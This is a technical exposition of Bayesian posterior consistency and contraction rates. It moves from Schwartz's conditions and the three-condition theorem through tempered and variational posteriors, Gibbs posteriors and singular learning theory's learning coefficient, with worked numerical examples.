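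Positive mass on every KL neighbourhood is not enough by itself either. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* describes an example found by Barron, Schervish and Wasserman, in which the prior puts too much mass on a class rich enough to match any chance pattern in the data. In a version that uses the same idea, the data are uniform on [0, 1]. Half of the prior mass goes to a list of good hypotheses, where the k-th has excess risk 1/k and prior probability proportional to 2^(−k). The other half goes to levels N = 1, 2, 3, … in proportion to 1/N². Level N divides the interval into 2N² equal cells, and each of its hypotheses has density 2 on half of the cells and 0 on the rest.

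At a level N ≥ n, about one in 2^n of these hypotheses allows all n observations, and each that does has 2^n times the likelihood of the truth. The average likelihood at that level is therefore close to that of the truth. With n = 1000, the levels with N ≥ n together contribute at least 0.0002 times the truth's likelihood to the denominator of Bayes' rule, while the good hypotheses typically contribute about exp(−53) times it. Nearly all the posterior mass therefore goes to hypotheses that rule out half of the interval. Schwartz's second condition fails because the hypotheses at a high level, averaged over all choices of cells, predict almost exactly what the uniform distribution predicts, so no test can separate them from it.

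### The three-condition theorem

In *Convergence rates of posterior distributions* (2000), Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart turned Schwartz's argument into a theorem about rates. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), Shen and Wasserman obtained a similar result at about the same time, and both results built on Barron's idea of ignoring parts of the class with negligible prior mass.

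Let B_n be the set of hypotheses whose excess loss on one observation, ln(p*/p_h), has a mean of at most ε_n² and a mean square of at most ε_n². Suppose that ε_n tends to zero while nε_n² tends to infinity, and that for some constant C and some part H_n of the class:

- the prior mass near the truth satisfies π(B_n) ≥ exp(−Cnε_n²);
- at most exp(nε_n²) Hellinger balls of radius ε_n cover H_n;
- the prior mass outside H_n is at most exp(−(C + 4)nε_n²).

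Then, for a large enough constant M, the posterior mass at Hellinger distance more than Mε_n from h* tends to zero in probability.

The first condition has the same form as the regret bounds. Taking logarithms gives ln(1/π(B_n)) ≤ Cnε_n², so the smallest ε_n that satisfies it balances the two terms of nε² + ln(1/π(B_ε)). The second condition depends on the class, not on the prior. In many problems, the smallest ε_n that satisfies it is the best rate any method can achieve. Ghosal and colleagues connect the two conditions by noting that if a smallest cover has exp(nε_n²) balls and the prior spreads its mass evenly across them, each ball receives about exp(−nε_n²), which is the mass the first condition requires, up to the constant C.

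### Bounding the denominator from below

Dividing the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule by the likelihood of h* turns the denominator into

D = ∫ exp(−(L(h) − L(h*))) dπ(h).

The proof drops all hypotheses outside B_n and applies Jensen's inequality to the rest, as the regret bound for a continuum did. With π_B for the prior restricted to B_n,

ln D ≥ ln π(B_n) − π_B[L − L(h*)].

The last term is a sum of n independent contributions, one for each observation. Its mean is at most nε_n², by the definition of B_n, and so is its variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, it exceeds 2nε_n² with probability at most 1/(nε_n²). Otherwise

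D ≥ π(B_n) exp(−2nε_n²) ≥ exp(−(C + 2)nε_n²).

For n = 10,000 and ε_n = 0.1, nε_n² is 100 and the failure probability is at most 1%.

The definition also limits the mean square because the regret on one sample can be far above its mean. Suppose h agrees with h* except about an event of probability 1/10,000, to which h gives a probability smaller by a factor of exp(100). The mean excess loss is about 0.01 per observation, or 100 over 10,000 observations, which the first part of the definition allows. But in 8% of samples the event occurs at least three times, and the total excess loss is then about 300 or more. The mean square of the excess loss per observation is about 1, a hundred times the limit.

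Some models cannot meet the limit on the mean square. Kleijn and Zhao consider distributions on the integers k ≥ 2 with probabilities proportional to 1/(k^a (ln k)³), where a ≥ 1 is unknown. If the true value is a = 1, every other value has a finite excess risk, but its squared excess loss has an infinite mean. The first condition therefore fails unless the prior gives positive probability to a = 1 exactly. Kleijn and Zhao show that a mild integrability condition on the model can replace the limit, so that only the prior mass of {h: Δ(h) < ε_n²} matters, and they derive a rate for this example.

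### Bounding the numerator from above

The numerator for a set of distant hypotheses is the integral of the likelihood ratio exp(−(L(h) − L(h*))) over that set. For each h, this ratio has an expected value of at most 1 under the true distribution. The expected numerator for the hypotheses outside H_n is therefore at most their prior mass, which the third condition bounds by exp(−(C + 4)nε_n²). This bound is smaller than the denominator by a factor of exp(−2nε_n²), so these hypotheses have negligible posterior mass.

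The distant hypotheses inside H_n may have most of the prior mass, so they need the tests. For a single h at Hellinger distance H from h*, it is enough to compare likelihoods. Under h*, the probability that h has at least as high a likelihood is at most the expected square root of the likelihood ratio, and this equals

(1 − H²/2)^n ≤ exp(−nH²/2).

The probability of the opposite error under h has the same bound. At H = 0.1 and n = 10,000, each error has probability at most exp(−50). Le Cam and Birgé extended such tests to balls, so that one test can separate h* from every hypothesis within H/2 of h, with error probabilities of at most exp(−nH²/8).

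We now use balls to cover the hypotheses in H_n that are more than Mε_n from h*, and reject h* if the test for any ball rejects it. There are at most exp(nε_n²) balls at each distance, so the probability of a false rejection is of order exp(nε_n² − M²nε_n²/8), which tends to zero if M² > 8. The expected likelihood ratio under h*, counting only samples where the test accepts h*, is the probability under h that the test wrongly accepts h*. The expected numerator is therefore at most exp(−M²nε_n²/8). If M² ≥ 8(C + 4), this too is at most exp(−2nε_n²) times the denominator, which completes the proof. For C = 1, M has to be at least about 6.3, so the theorem gives a rate but not a sharp radius.

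Prior mass near the truth is needed only to bound the denominator. The covering and the third condition are used to bound the numerator, and a learning rate below 1 makes both unnecessary. *Convergence rates of posterior distributions for noniid observations* (2007) extends the same method to data that are not independent draws from one distribution. When the observations are independent but have different distributions, the squared distance becomes the average of the squared Hellinger distances for the individual observations.

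### Rates in finite dimensions

Suppose that d parameters describe the hypotheses, and that both the Hellinger distance and √Δ are proportional to the error in the parameters. A prior with a density bounded away from zero then gives B_n a mass of at least (ε_n/c)^d, and the first condition becomes

d ln(c/ε_n) ≤ Cnε_n².

This and the covering condition both hold for ε_n of order √(d ln n/n), which is 0.096 when d = 10 and n = 10,000. The left-hand side is then about (d/2) ln n, as in the regret bound for smooth losses.

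The best possible rate is √(d/n), or 0.032 in the example. The logarithm appears because the theorem compares the mass of a small ball with the whole prior, including hypotheses so poor that the data rule them out at once. Ghosal and colleagues remove it by comparing nearby masses only. For every large j, the refined condition requires

π(jε_n < H ≤ 2jε_n)/π(B_n) ≤ exp(Knε_n²j²/2),

where K is the constant in the exponent of the tests. A shell j times further out may have much more mass, because the tests also reject its members much more reliably. In d dimensions, the ratio on the left is at most (aj)^d for some constant a. It doesn't depend on ε_n, so the condition holds once nε_n² is a large enough multiple of d. The number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover a shell between ε and 2ε doesn't depend on ε either. The posterior then contracts at the rate 1/√n for fixed d. Catoni's localised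 prior removed the logarithm from the PAC-Bayes bound by a similar comparison.

### Rates for smooth functions

The theorem is more informative for classes without a finite dimension. Take functions of d inputs with smoothness β. For β up to 1, this means that the function changes by at most a constant times s^β over a distance s, and for larger β it refers to higher derivatives. To approximate such a function to within ε, one can divide the space of inputs into cells of side about ε^(1/β) and use a constant or a polynomial on each. That takes about ε^(−d/β) cells. A well-spread prior has to get each cell roughly right, so ln(1/π(B_ε)) is of order ε^(−d/β), apart from logarithms. Setting this equal to nε² gives

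ε_n = n^(−β/(2β+d)).

For standard smoothness classes, no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. The table shows how much more data it takes to halve the error.

| Class | Rate | Factor by which n must grow to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of parameters | n^(−1/2) | 4 |
| β = 2, one input | n^(−2/5) | 5.7 |
| β = 1, one input | n^(−1/3) | 8 |
| β = 1, ten inputs | n^(−1/12) | 4,096 |
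| β = 10, ten inputs | n^(−1/3) | 8 |

Ghosal and colleagues show that suitable priors achieve the rate for smooth densities on an interval. For each scale ε_j, they cover the class with pairs of functions that bound each density from below and above, rescale the upper functions so that they integrate to one, and put a uniform prior on the results. They mix these priors over all j with weights λ_j that fall no faster than a power of 1/j. At sample size n, only the prior at level j = n has to put enough mass near the true density. Its weight adds ln(1/λ_n), which is of order ln n, to a negative log prior mass of order nε_n². The same construction gives the rate n^(−1/3) for non-increasing densities, which agrees with the excess loss of order n^(1/3) that Hore and colleagues found for their mixture.

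### Gaussian process priors

Priors on a finite grid of functions are convenient in proofs but awkward to compute with. A common alternative is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. One example is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. For Gaussian process priors, the prior-mass condition depends on small-ball probabilities, the probabilities that the random function W stays within ε of zero everywhere.

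For Brownian motion on [0, 1], this probability is about (4/3.14) exp(−1.23/ε²) when ε is small. At ε = 0.1 it is about 3 × 10^(−54). A ball around another function f has less mass, but there is a limit to how much less. If f starts at zero and has a derivative f′,

P(|W − f| < ε everywhere) ≥ exp(−½∫f′²) P(|W| < ε everywhere).

For f(x) = 2x, the integral is 4 and the shift adds only 2 to the logarithm of the inverse mass, which is already 123. A rougher f may have no derivative, so the proof approximates it to within ε by a smoother function and uses that function's integral. Castillo calls the sum of the two terms the concentration function. For a truth of smoothness β below 1, it is at most of order

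ε^(−2) + ε^(−2(1−β)/β).

In regression with normal noise, the posterior contracts at the rate ε_n where the concentration function equals nε_n². The first term alone would give n^(−1/4) and the second n^(−β/2), so the rate is the slower of the two. It matches the best possible rate n^(−β/(2β+1)) only at β = 1/2, which is roughly the smoothness of Brownian motion. Gaussian process priors don't require a separate covering argument, because the same equation also implies the theorem's covering and negligible-mass conditions.

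More generally, Castillo gives the rate n^(−min(α,β)/(2α+1)) for a Gaussian prior of smoothness α when the true function has smoothness β. For β = 1 and n = 10,000, a prior with α = 1 gives 0.046, ignoring constants. If the prior is too rough, with α = 1/2, the rate is 0.10, because most of its mass is on functions that vary too much. If it is too smooth, with α = 2, the rate is 0.16, because functions as rough as the truth have too little mass. Heavier tails help when the prior is too smooth. If the prior builds the function from independent random coefficients, replacing their normal distribution with a Laplace distribution improves the rate from n^(−1/5) to n^(−1/4).

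### Adapting to unknown smoothness

A statistician seldom knows β. The remedy is to put a prior on the smoothness level as well. If level k has probability π(k) and its own prior π_k, the mixture gives any set B at least the mass π(k)π_k(B). Therefore

ln(1/π(B)) ≤ ln(1/π(k)) + ln(1/π_k(B)) for every k.

The unknown level adds only ln(1/π(k)), as in Jun and Ohn's mixture of learners.

Castillo works this out for step functions on [0, 1] with k equal steps and independent random heights. For a true function of smoothness β ≤ 1, the best k is of order (n/ln n)^(1/(2β+1)), and the rate is (ln n/n)^(β/(2β+1)). With β = 1 and n = 10,000, k is about 10 and nε_n² is about 95. A prior π(k) proportional to exp(−k ln k) adds about 24 to the logarithm of the inverse mass, which changes the constant but not the rate. Since the statistician does not have to choose k, the same prior also works for β =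 1/2, where about 33 steps are best. The rapid decrease of π(k) also keeps the mass of very complicated step functions small enough for the third condition.

For Gaussian priors, the statistician can draw the prior's smoothness α from an exponential distribution with mean 1. When the true function has smoothness β = 1 and n = 10,000, the probability that α falls within 1/ln n of β is about 0.08. Drawing α at random therefore adds about −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.5 to the negative log prior mass, which is of order nε_n² ≈ 21.5. Castillo reports that the posterior then achieves the best rate for every β, up to logarithmic factors.

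Another approach starts from a very smooth Gaussian process and stretches or compresses it along the horizontal axis by a random factor. With a fixed factor, convergence may be as slow as a power of 1/ln n, because the process puts extremely little mass near a rough function. A random factor with an exponential distribution gives the best rate for every β, again up to logarithms. Statisticians also estimate the smoothness by maximising the marginal likelihood, which works for some of these priors. The prior then depends on the data, so the proof above does not apply as it stands.

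### Other criteria for the prior

KL neighbourhoods are sometimes useless. Suppose the observations lie in an interval of length 1 whose position θ is unknown. The KL divergence between any two hypotheses with different θ is infinite, because each allows values that the other rules out. With a continuous prior on θ, every KL neighbourhood of the truth therefore has prior mass zero, even though we can locate the interval very well from the data.

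Kleijn and Zhao therefore allow other neighbourhoods. They split the distant hypotheses into finitely many pieces V_i and match each with a set B_i of positive prior mass. The main requirement is that, for some power a between 0 and 1,

E[(p/q)^a] < 1

under the true distribution, uniformly over q in B_i and over p in V_i and all mixtures of its members. The weight of V_i relative to B_i then falls exponentially. In most models this amounts to requiring that B_i be closer to the truth than V_i in KL divergence, so Schwartz's condition remains the natural one. But the new criterion also gives consistency in a model with unknown interval endpoints, for which no prior satisfies Schwartz's condition. It also shows that positive mass on Hellinger balls is enough if finitely many balls of any radius cover the class and ∫p²/q stays bounded for all p in the class and all q near the truth. The truncated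 geometric distributions violate this last condition, since q is zero where p is not.

Stephen Walker replaced the finite cover with an upper limit on the prior. If countably many small Hellinger balls V_i cover the class, the sum of √π(V_i) must be finite. The prior with half-empty cells fails this test because each level spreads its mass over so many balls that the square roots add up to far more than the mass itself. Walker's condition is often easier to check, but *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions* (2012) proves that a condition of this type is stronger than the covering and negligible-mass conditions of Ghosal and colleagues.

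### Rates for wrong models

If the class does not contain the true distribution, the posterior cannot converge to it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, show that the posterior concentrates around the hypothesis h* with the lowest excess risk, under conditions that resemble the earlier ones. The prior must assign mass at least exp(−Cnε_n²) to hypotheses whose excess loss relative to h* has mean and mean square at most ε_n². The same argument as before then bounds the denominator.

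The numerator causes more difficulty. When the model is wrong, the likelihood ratio p_h/p_h* can have an expected value above 1, so ordinary Hellinger tests no longer control it. Kleijn and van der Vaart cover the distant hypotheses with convex sets on which

−ln E[(p_h/p_h*)^a] ≥ ε²/4 for some a between 0 and 1,

and count those sets instead of balls. The earlier example with hypotheses 0.2 and 0.8 and a real coin of 0.6 meets this condition. The expected ratio of the worse hypothesis to the better is 1.75 for a = 1, but at a ≈ 0.15 the expected power is 0.98. It falls to 0.98^1000, or about 10^(−9), over 1000 tosses. Bayes' rule therefore finds the better coin eventually, even though its learning rate of 1 is well above the safe value of 0.29.

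One application is regression in which the model assumes normal errors but the real errors have another distribution. Under suitable conditions, the posterior still converges to the true regression function, just as least squares does. This result concerns large samples, so it does not rule out severe overfitting at smaller sample sizes, such as Grünwald and van Ommen observed.

Lian's *On rates of convergence for posterior distributions under misspecification* obtains similar rates without tests by extending a method of Walker's. Lian considers the total weight of each convex set, raised to a power a, and shows that its expected value shrinks by a constant factor with each observation. The exponent a must be the same for all the sets, which is slightly more restrictive, but Lian found such an exponent in all of Kleijn and van der Vaart's examples.

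## Why does a tempered posterior need only prior mass?

For ordinary Bayesian updating, the three-condition theorem uses covering numbers and a limit on stray prior mass to keep distant hypotheses from gaining too much weight. With a learning rate η below 1, the expected weight of a distant hypothesis falls exponentially with n even without those two conditions, so we need only the condition on prior mass near the truth. We again assume that the class contains the true distribution h*, with density p*, and that ε is a distance. Papers on this subject usually write α for η.

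### The expected power of the likelihood ratio

The proof measures how far a hypothesis h is from the truth by the Rényi divergence of order η,

D_η(h) = −(1/(1 − η)) ln ∫ p_h^η p*^(1−η).

The Rényi divergence of order η is never negative, and it is zero only when p_h = p*. For normal distributions with variance 1 and means a distance m apart, it equals ηm²/2. At η = 1/2 it is −2 ln(1 − H²/2), which is at least the squared Hellinger distance H². Any two orders strictly between 0 and 1 give divergences within a constant factor of each other, so a bound for one such η also gives a convergence rate in Hellinger distance.

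The likelihood ratio of h to h* on n observations is exp(−(L(h) − L(h*))). If we raise it to the power η and average over samples, each observation contributes a factor of ∫ p_h^η p*^(1−η). Hence

E[exp(−η(L(h) − L(h*)))] = exp(−n(1 − η)D_η(h)).

For η = 1/2, H = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this is about 2 × 10^(−22).

The rest follows the proof of Catoni's bound. We move the right-hand side into the exponent and average over the prior:

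E[π[exp(n(1 − η)D_η − η(L − L(h*)))]] = 1.

Jensen's inequality and the variational formula then give, for the tempered posterior ρ_η,

n(1 − η) E[ρ_η[D_η]] ≤ E[ηρ_η[L − L(h*)] + KL(ρ_η‖π)].

The tempered posterior minimises the expression in the brackets on the right, so any fixed distribution ρ can only make it larger or leave it equal. For a fixed ρ, the expected value of ρ[L − L(h*)] is nρ[Δ], where Δ(h) is the excess risk. Therefore

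E[ρ_η[D_η]] ≤ (ηρ[Δ] + KL(ρ‖π)/n)/(1 − η).

Alquier and Ridgway (2017), in *Concentration of tempered posteriors and of their variational approximations*, prove the bound in this form. If the hypotheses with Δ(h) ≤ ε² have prior mass of at least exp(−nε²), restricting the prior to them gives

E[ρ_η[D_η]] ≤ ε²(1 + η)/(1 − η).

For n = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and η = 1/2, the average squared Hellinger distance under the posterior is therefore at most 0.03 in expectation. With the same prior mass, the three-condition theorem bounds the posterior mass only at Hellinger distances above about 0.63, or 0.40 when squared.

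Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang (2016), in *Bayesian fractional posteriors*, prove a version that holds on most samples. Suppose that π(B_n) ≥ exp(−nε²), where B_n is the neighbourhood of the truth from the three-condition theorem, with radius ε. With one choice of the theorem's constants, the posterior mass of the hypotheses with

D_η(h) ≥ 5ε²/(1 − η)

is then at most exp(−nε²), with probability at least 1 − 1/(2nε²). In the example, at most exp(−100) of the posterior mass lies beyond a Hellinger distance of 0.32, on at least 99.5% of samples. The printed proof leaves the factor π(B_n) out of its lower bound on the denominator. Restoring it makes no difference at η = 1/2, but for η above 2/3 the argument gives 6 in place of 5.

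The idea is older than these theorems. Walker and Hjort (2001), in *On Bayesian consistency*, proved Hellinger consistency for η = 1/2, and Xing and Ranneby (2012), in *On strong Hellinger consistency of posterior distributions*, extended the result to every η between 0 and 1. Walker and Hjort described the tempered posterior as an ordinary posterior with a data-dependent prior. Since exp(−ηL) = exp(−L) exp((1 − η)L), tempering multiplies the prior by exp((1 − η)L) before applying Bayes' rule, which penalises hypotheses that fit the sample very closely. Zhang, in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, had also studied the convergence of Bayesian posteriors by measuring complexity with the KL divergence from the prior instead of the logarithm of a covering number.

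### Why the argument fails at η = 1

As η approaches 1, the exponent n(1 − η)D_η(h) shrinks to zero for any h with a bounded density ratio. At η = 1 the expected likelihood ratio of such a hypothesis is 1, however far it is from h*, provided it gives no probability to events that are impossible under h*. The expected numerator then does not depend on distance from h*, which is why the proof for ordinary updating needs tests.

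The original example with half-empty cells shows that this is more than a gap in the proof. In *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* (1999), Barron, Schervish and Wasserman take uniform data on [0, 1] and give half of the prior mass to the densities

p_θ(x) = exp(−θ + √(2θ) Φ^(−1)(x)), 0 < θ < 1,

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal. The excess risk of p_θ is exactly θ. The prior density of θ is proportional to exp(−1/θ), so every KL neighbourhood of the truth has positive mass. The other half goes to the same half-empty step densities as before, each of which has a Hellinger distance of about 0.77 from the truth.

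After 1000 observations, the step densities contribute at least 0.00004 times the likelihood of the truth to the denominator of Bayes' rule. When the average of Φ^(−1)(x) over the sample is negative, which happens half of the time, the good densities contribute at most about 10^(−27) times that likelihood. Barron and colleagues prove that the posterior mass of the step densities comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often.

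The step densities outweigh the good ones because the few that fit the whole sample, about one in 2^n, each have a likelihood advantage of 2^n, which cancels their small share. Tempering reduces the advantage to 2^(ηn) but leaves the share unchanged, so their contribution falls to about 2^(−(1−η)n). In the general formula, D_η is ln 2 for every step density and every η. The good densities contribute about exp(−2√(ηn)), mostly from θ near 1/√(ηn). The table compares the two contributions, ignoring sampling variation and factors that change only as a power of n.

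| η | Step densities, n = 1000 | Good densities, n = 1000 | Step densities, n = 10,000 | Good densities, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10^(−151) | 10^(−19) | 10^(−1505) | 10^(−61) |
| 0.9 | 10^(−30) | 10^(−26) | 10^(−301) | 10^(−82) |
| 0.95 | 10^(−15) | 10^(−27) | 10^(−151) | 10^(−85) |
| 1 | 1 | 10^(−27) | 1 | 10^(−87) |

At η = 0.95, the posterior is still wrong after 1000 observations but right after 10,000. For any fixed η below 1, the good densities eventually dominate. The prior mass within excess risk ε² is about exp(−1/ε²), and setting 1/ε² equal to nε² gives a Hellinger rate of n^(−1/4). Bhattacharya and colleagues state the rate as n^(−1/3), but they take the prior mass to be exp(−C/ε), as if the limit on the KL divergence were ε instead of ε².

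How much this example should worry a Bayesian is open to dispute. Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, call it the only known case of Hellinger inconsistency when every KL neighbourhood has positive prior mass. They show that the same prior gives a consistent posterior for every other density in the model, so designing it required knowing that the truth was uniform. They also prove that inconsistency requires a similar coincidence in models where the posterior settles on bounded values of the likelihood ratio per observation. For some γ > 0 and infinitely many n, the hypotheses whose likelihood exceeds that of the truth by a factor of about exp(γn) must have a prior mass of about exp(−γn).

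If Bariletto and Walker are right, few statisticians need tempering to avoid inconsistency. But their theorem gives no rates, and proving a rate for ordinary updating usually still requires the extra conditions.

### Priors that become easier to analyse

Those extra conditions restrict the choice of prior. The standard proof for a smooth Gaussian process with a random horizontal scale requires the scale's distribution to have light tails, because a heavy tail puts too much mass on very wiggly functions. Under tempering, Bhattacharya and colleagues need only a lower bound on the scale's density, and they obtain the best rate for every smoothness level, up to logarithms, even with heavy tails. They prove a similar result for densities modelled as mixtures of normal distributions.

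In other problems the covering numbers are hard to calculate. Suppose we want to estimate a convex function of d inputs, with bounded slope, from observations with normal noise. Bhattacharya and colleagues use the maximum of k random linear functions as the prior, with k also random. The maximum of about ε^(−d/2) linear functions can come within ε of the true function, and a draw from the prior has to be close to each of these linear functions. The negative log prior mass is therefore of order ε^(−d/2), up to a logarithm, and setting this equal to nε² gives the rate n^(−2/(4+d)). This matches the best possible rate, again up to logarithms, and the proof doesn't require covering numbers for the convex functions.

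### What tempering costs

The factor (1 + η)/(1 − η) is 3 at η = 1/2, 19 at η = 0.9 and 199 at η = 0.99. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe this growth as a trade-off for the weaker conditions. In well-behaved models, though, it comes from the proof rather than the posterior. For example, with normal observations of variance 1, d unknown means and a very wide prior, a vector of means drawn from the tempered posterior has an expected squared distance of (1 + 1/η)d/n from the true one. This distance falls smoothly as η rises to 1.

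Still, any bound that uses only prior mass needs a factor of this order. In the example of Barron and colleagues, the step densities dominate the posterior whenever 1 − η is below about 2.9/√n. The posterior average of D_η is then close to ln 2, although ε² is only of order 1/√n. A valid bound must therefore multiply ε² by at least a constant times √n, which is of order 1/(1 − η) when 1 − η is of order 1/√n.

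Tempering also widens credible sets, the regions that contain a given share of the posterior mass. In regression with normal noise of variance σ², the tempered posterior is the ordinary posterior for noise of variance σ²/η. With η = 1/2 and a very wide prior, credible intervals are 1.41 times as wide as under Bayes' rule, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true value in about 99.4% of samples. With a more informative prior, the estimates stay closer to the prior mean than under Bayes' rule, because each observation counts for half as much.

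The user also has to choose η. If the model is correct, every fixed η between 0 and 1 gives the same rate, and the bound on squared Hellinger distance is smallest at η = 1/2. If the model is wrong, the safe values depend on the unknown source.

None of these drawbacks changes the rate. Prior mass near the truth was already one of the three classical conditions, so whenever the three-condition theorem gives a rate ε_n, the tempered posterior also achieves it, up to constants. A statistician who mainly wants a good estimate of a complicated function may accept wider intervals for a simpler guarantee, but one who trusts the model and needs accurate intervals has less reason to temper.

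### Variational approximations

Large models often make the exact posterior too expensive to compute. Variational Bayes replaces it with the closest member of a convenient family F, such as the normal distributions, where closeness means a small KL(ρ‖ρ_η). By the identity behind the variational formula, this is the same as minimising

ηρ[L] + KL(ρ‖π) over ρ in F.

The proof for the exact tempered posterior used only the fact that it minimises this sum. For the approximation ρ̃, the same steps therefore lead to

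E[ρ̃[D_η]] ≤ min over ρ in F of (ηρ[Δ] + KL(ρ‖π)/n)/(1 − η).

The restricted prior is usually not in F, so prior mass alone is no longer enough. Alquier and Ridgway instead require F to contain a distribution whose average excess risk is at most ε² and whose KL divergence from the prior is at most nε². The approximation then satisfies the same bound as the exact posterior, ε²(1 + η)/(1 − η).

Suppose ten unknown means each have a true value of 1, and the prior is standard normal. The observations are normal with variance 1, so Δ is half the squared distance from the true means. For n = 10,000, a normal distribution centred at the truth with variance 1/n in each coordinate has an average excess risk of 0.0005, and its divergence from the prior is about 46. At η = 1/2 the bound is 0.0097, which is of order d ln n/n, as for an exact posterior. The coordinates of this distribution are independent,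 so the result also holds for a family that ignores all correlations between parameters.

Alquier and Ridgway apply the theorem to logistic regression and to matrix completion, which predicts missing entries in a table, such as users' ratings of films. In logistic regression the minimisation is convex, and they can guarantee concentration even if the user stops the algorithm after finitely many steps.

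The guarantee covers distance from the truth, not the accuracy of the approximation. If two parameters have a normal posterior with correlation 0.9, the best approximation with independent coordinates gives each parameter only 19% of its correct variance, so its credible intervals are less than half as wide as they should be. This narrowing can more than cancel the widening from tempering.

### Gibbs posteriors for general losses

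For other losses, no identity relates the expected exponential to a divergence, so Syring and Martin make the relation an assumption. They ask that, for some constants κ > 0 and r > 0 and every sufficiently small η, each hypothesis at a distance of more than δ from the best one, h*, satisfy

E[exp(−η(ℓ(h) − ℓ(h*)))] < exp(−κηδ^r).

The central condition only requires the left-hand side to be at most 1, but here it must fall as the distance grows. Bounded losses that satisfy the Bernstein condition meet this requirement with √Δ as the distance, r = 2 and κ = 1/2.

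One of Syring and Martin's applications is a medical cutoff, the smallest change in a measured outcome that patients notice as an improvement. Estimating this cutoff is a classification problem because it should separate patients who report feeling better from those who do not.

When r = 2, the condition on the loss bounds the expected numerator beyond a distance of Mε by exp(−κηnM²ε²). To bound the denominator, Syring and Martin assume prior mass of at least exp(−Cnε²) on the hypotheses whose excess loss has mean and variance both at most ε². If M is large enough, the expected posterior mass beyond Mε is at most of order 1/(nε²). If η falls with n, the required prior mass rises to exp(−Cnηε²), which can slow the rate. For example, setting η = 1/ln n increases ε² by at most another logarithmic factor for a class with finitely many parameters.

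Grünwald and Mehta need prior mass only where the mean excess loss is small, and they don't limit the variance of the excess loss. They bound the posterior average of the excess risk in expectation over samples, and the total excess loss of a fixed h enters the calculation only through its expected value, nΔ(h). Syring and Martin bound the posterior probability of a distant set. This probability is a ratio, so they need its denominator to be large on nearly every sample. They ensure this by limiting the variance, as the three-condition theorem does by limiting the mean square.

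In return, Syring and Martin obtain a stronger conclusion. For nε² = 100, the expected posterior mass beyond a fixed multiple of ε is of the order of 1%, and it falls further as nε² grows. With just a bound on the average excess risk, Markov's inequality limits the posterior mass to 1% only for hypotheses whose excess risk is more than 100 times that bound, whatever the sample size.

The same trade-off exists for logarithmic loss. In Kleijn and Zhao's family of distributions on the integers, with the true a equal to 1, any continuous prior gives B_n zero mass, so the theorem of Bhattacharya and colleagues does not apply. But Δ is at most proportional to a − 1, so a prior with positive density near a = 1 puts mass of order ε² on the set where Δ ≤ ε². Alquier and Ridgway's bound in expectation then limits the average of D_η to order (ln n)/n.

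## Which dimension does the prior mass measure?

For classes with d parameters, the earlier bounds contained terms such as d ln n and (d/2) ln n. The number of parameters affected these terms only through the rate at which the prior mass π(A_ε) shrinks with the tolerance ε. When many parameter settings predict equally well, the mass can shrink much more slowly than the parameter count suggests.

### Regular models and the Bayesian information criterion

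*Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) defines a model as regular if a single parameter vector minimises the risk, that vector lies inside the parameter region, and the matrix of second derivatives there is positive definite. The risk then rises quadratically in every direction from the minimum. If the prior density is also positive there, the prior mass is proportional to ε^(d/2), as for the smooth losses considered earlier.

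The best tolerance in the regret bound is of order 1/n, which gives ln(1/π(A_ε)) ≈ (d/2) ln n. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) obtains this quantity as a code length. A grid with spacing of order 1/√n in each parameter has on the order of n^(d/2) points, so specifying one takes (d/2) ln n nats plus a constant.

Gideon Schwarz used this term in 1978 for the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. Replacing the total loss by its quadratic approximation around the best-fitting parameters turns the marginal likelihood Z into a Gaussian integral, which gives

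−ln Z = min L + (d/2) ln n + terms that stay bounded as n grows.

BIC drops the bounded terms and selects the model with the smallest min L + (d/2) ln n. With 10,000 observations, an extra parameter improves the criterion only if it lowers the total logarithmic loss by more than 4.6.

### A singular example on the unit square

Suppose a learner predicts y as abx, where x is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the prior on (a, b) is uniform on the unit square. If y is pure noise with mean zero, the best prediction is 0, and under squared loss the excess risk is a²b². Every point on either axis is optimal, so the model is not regular, or in statisticians' terms, it is singular.

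The condition a²b² ≤ ε means that ab ≤ s, where s = √ε. If a is at most s, every b qualifies, and otherwise b can go up to s/a. The near-optimal area is therefore

s + ∫ (s/a) da from s to 1 = s(1 + ln(1/s)) = √ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

If the excess risk were a² + b² instead, the near-optimal set would be a quarter of a disc with radius √ε and area 0.785ε. At ε = 0.0001, the near-optimal area is 0.056 for a²b² and 0.000079 for a² + b², and the logarithms of the inverse areas are 2.9 and 9.5. The exponent of ε is 1/2 for a²b², apart from the logarithmic factor, and d/2 = 1 for a² + b². By symmetry, the near-optimal fractions are the same on the square from −1 to 1, which Levine (2026) uses for the singular example in *Math for AI safety*.

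*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that the set of optimal parameters does not determine the exponent by itself. An excess risk of a²b⁴ is zero on the same two axes as a²b², but it rises more slowly away from the axis b = 0. Its near-optimal area is 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2), which has exponent 1/4. The table gives ln(1/π(A_ε)) for all three cases.

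| Excess risk | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻⁸ | Limiting exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 4.8 | 9.5 | 14.1 | 18.7 | 1 |
| a²b² | 1.1 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 1/2 |
| a²b⁴ | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1/4 |

### The volume law

Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, showed that all these cases follow one law. As ε tends to zero,

π(A_ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

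for some constant c > 0. The exponent λ is a positive rational number called the real log canonical threshold, or the learning coefficient. The whole number m, between 1 and d, is its multiplicity. The law holds on a bounded parameter region if the prior density is smooth and positive and the excess risk is analytic, which means that a power series represents it near every point. For a²b², λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

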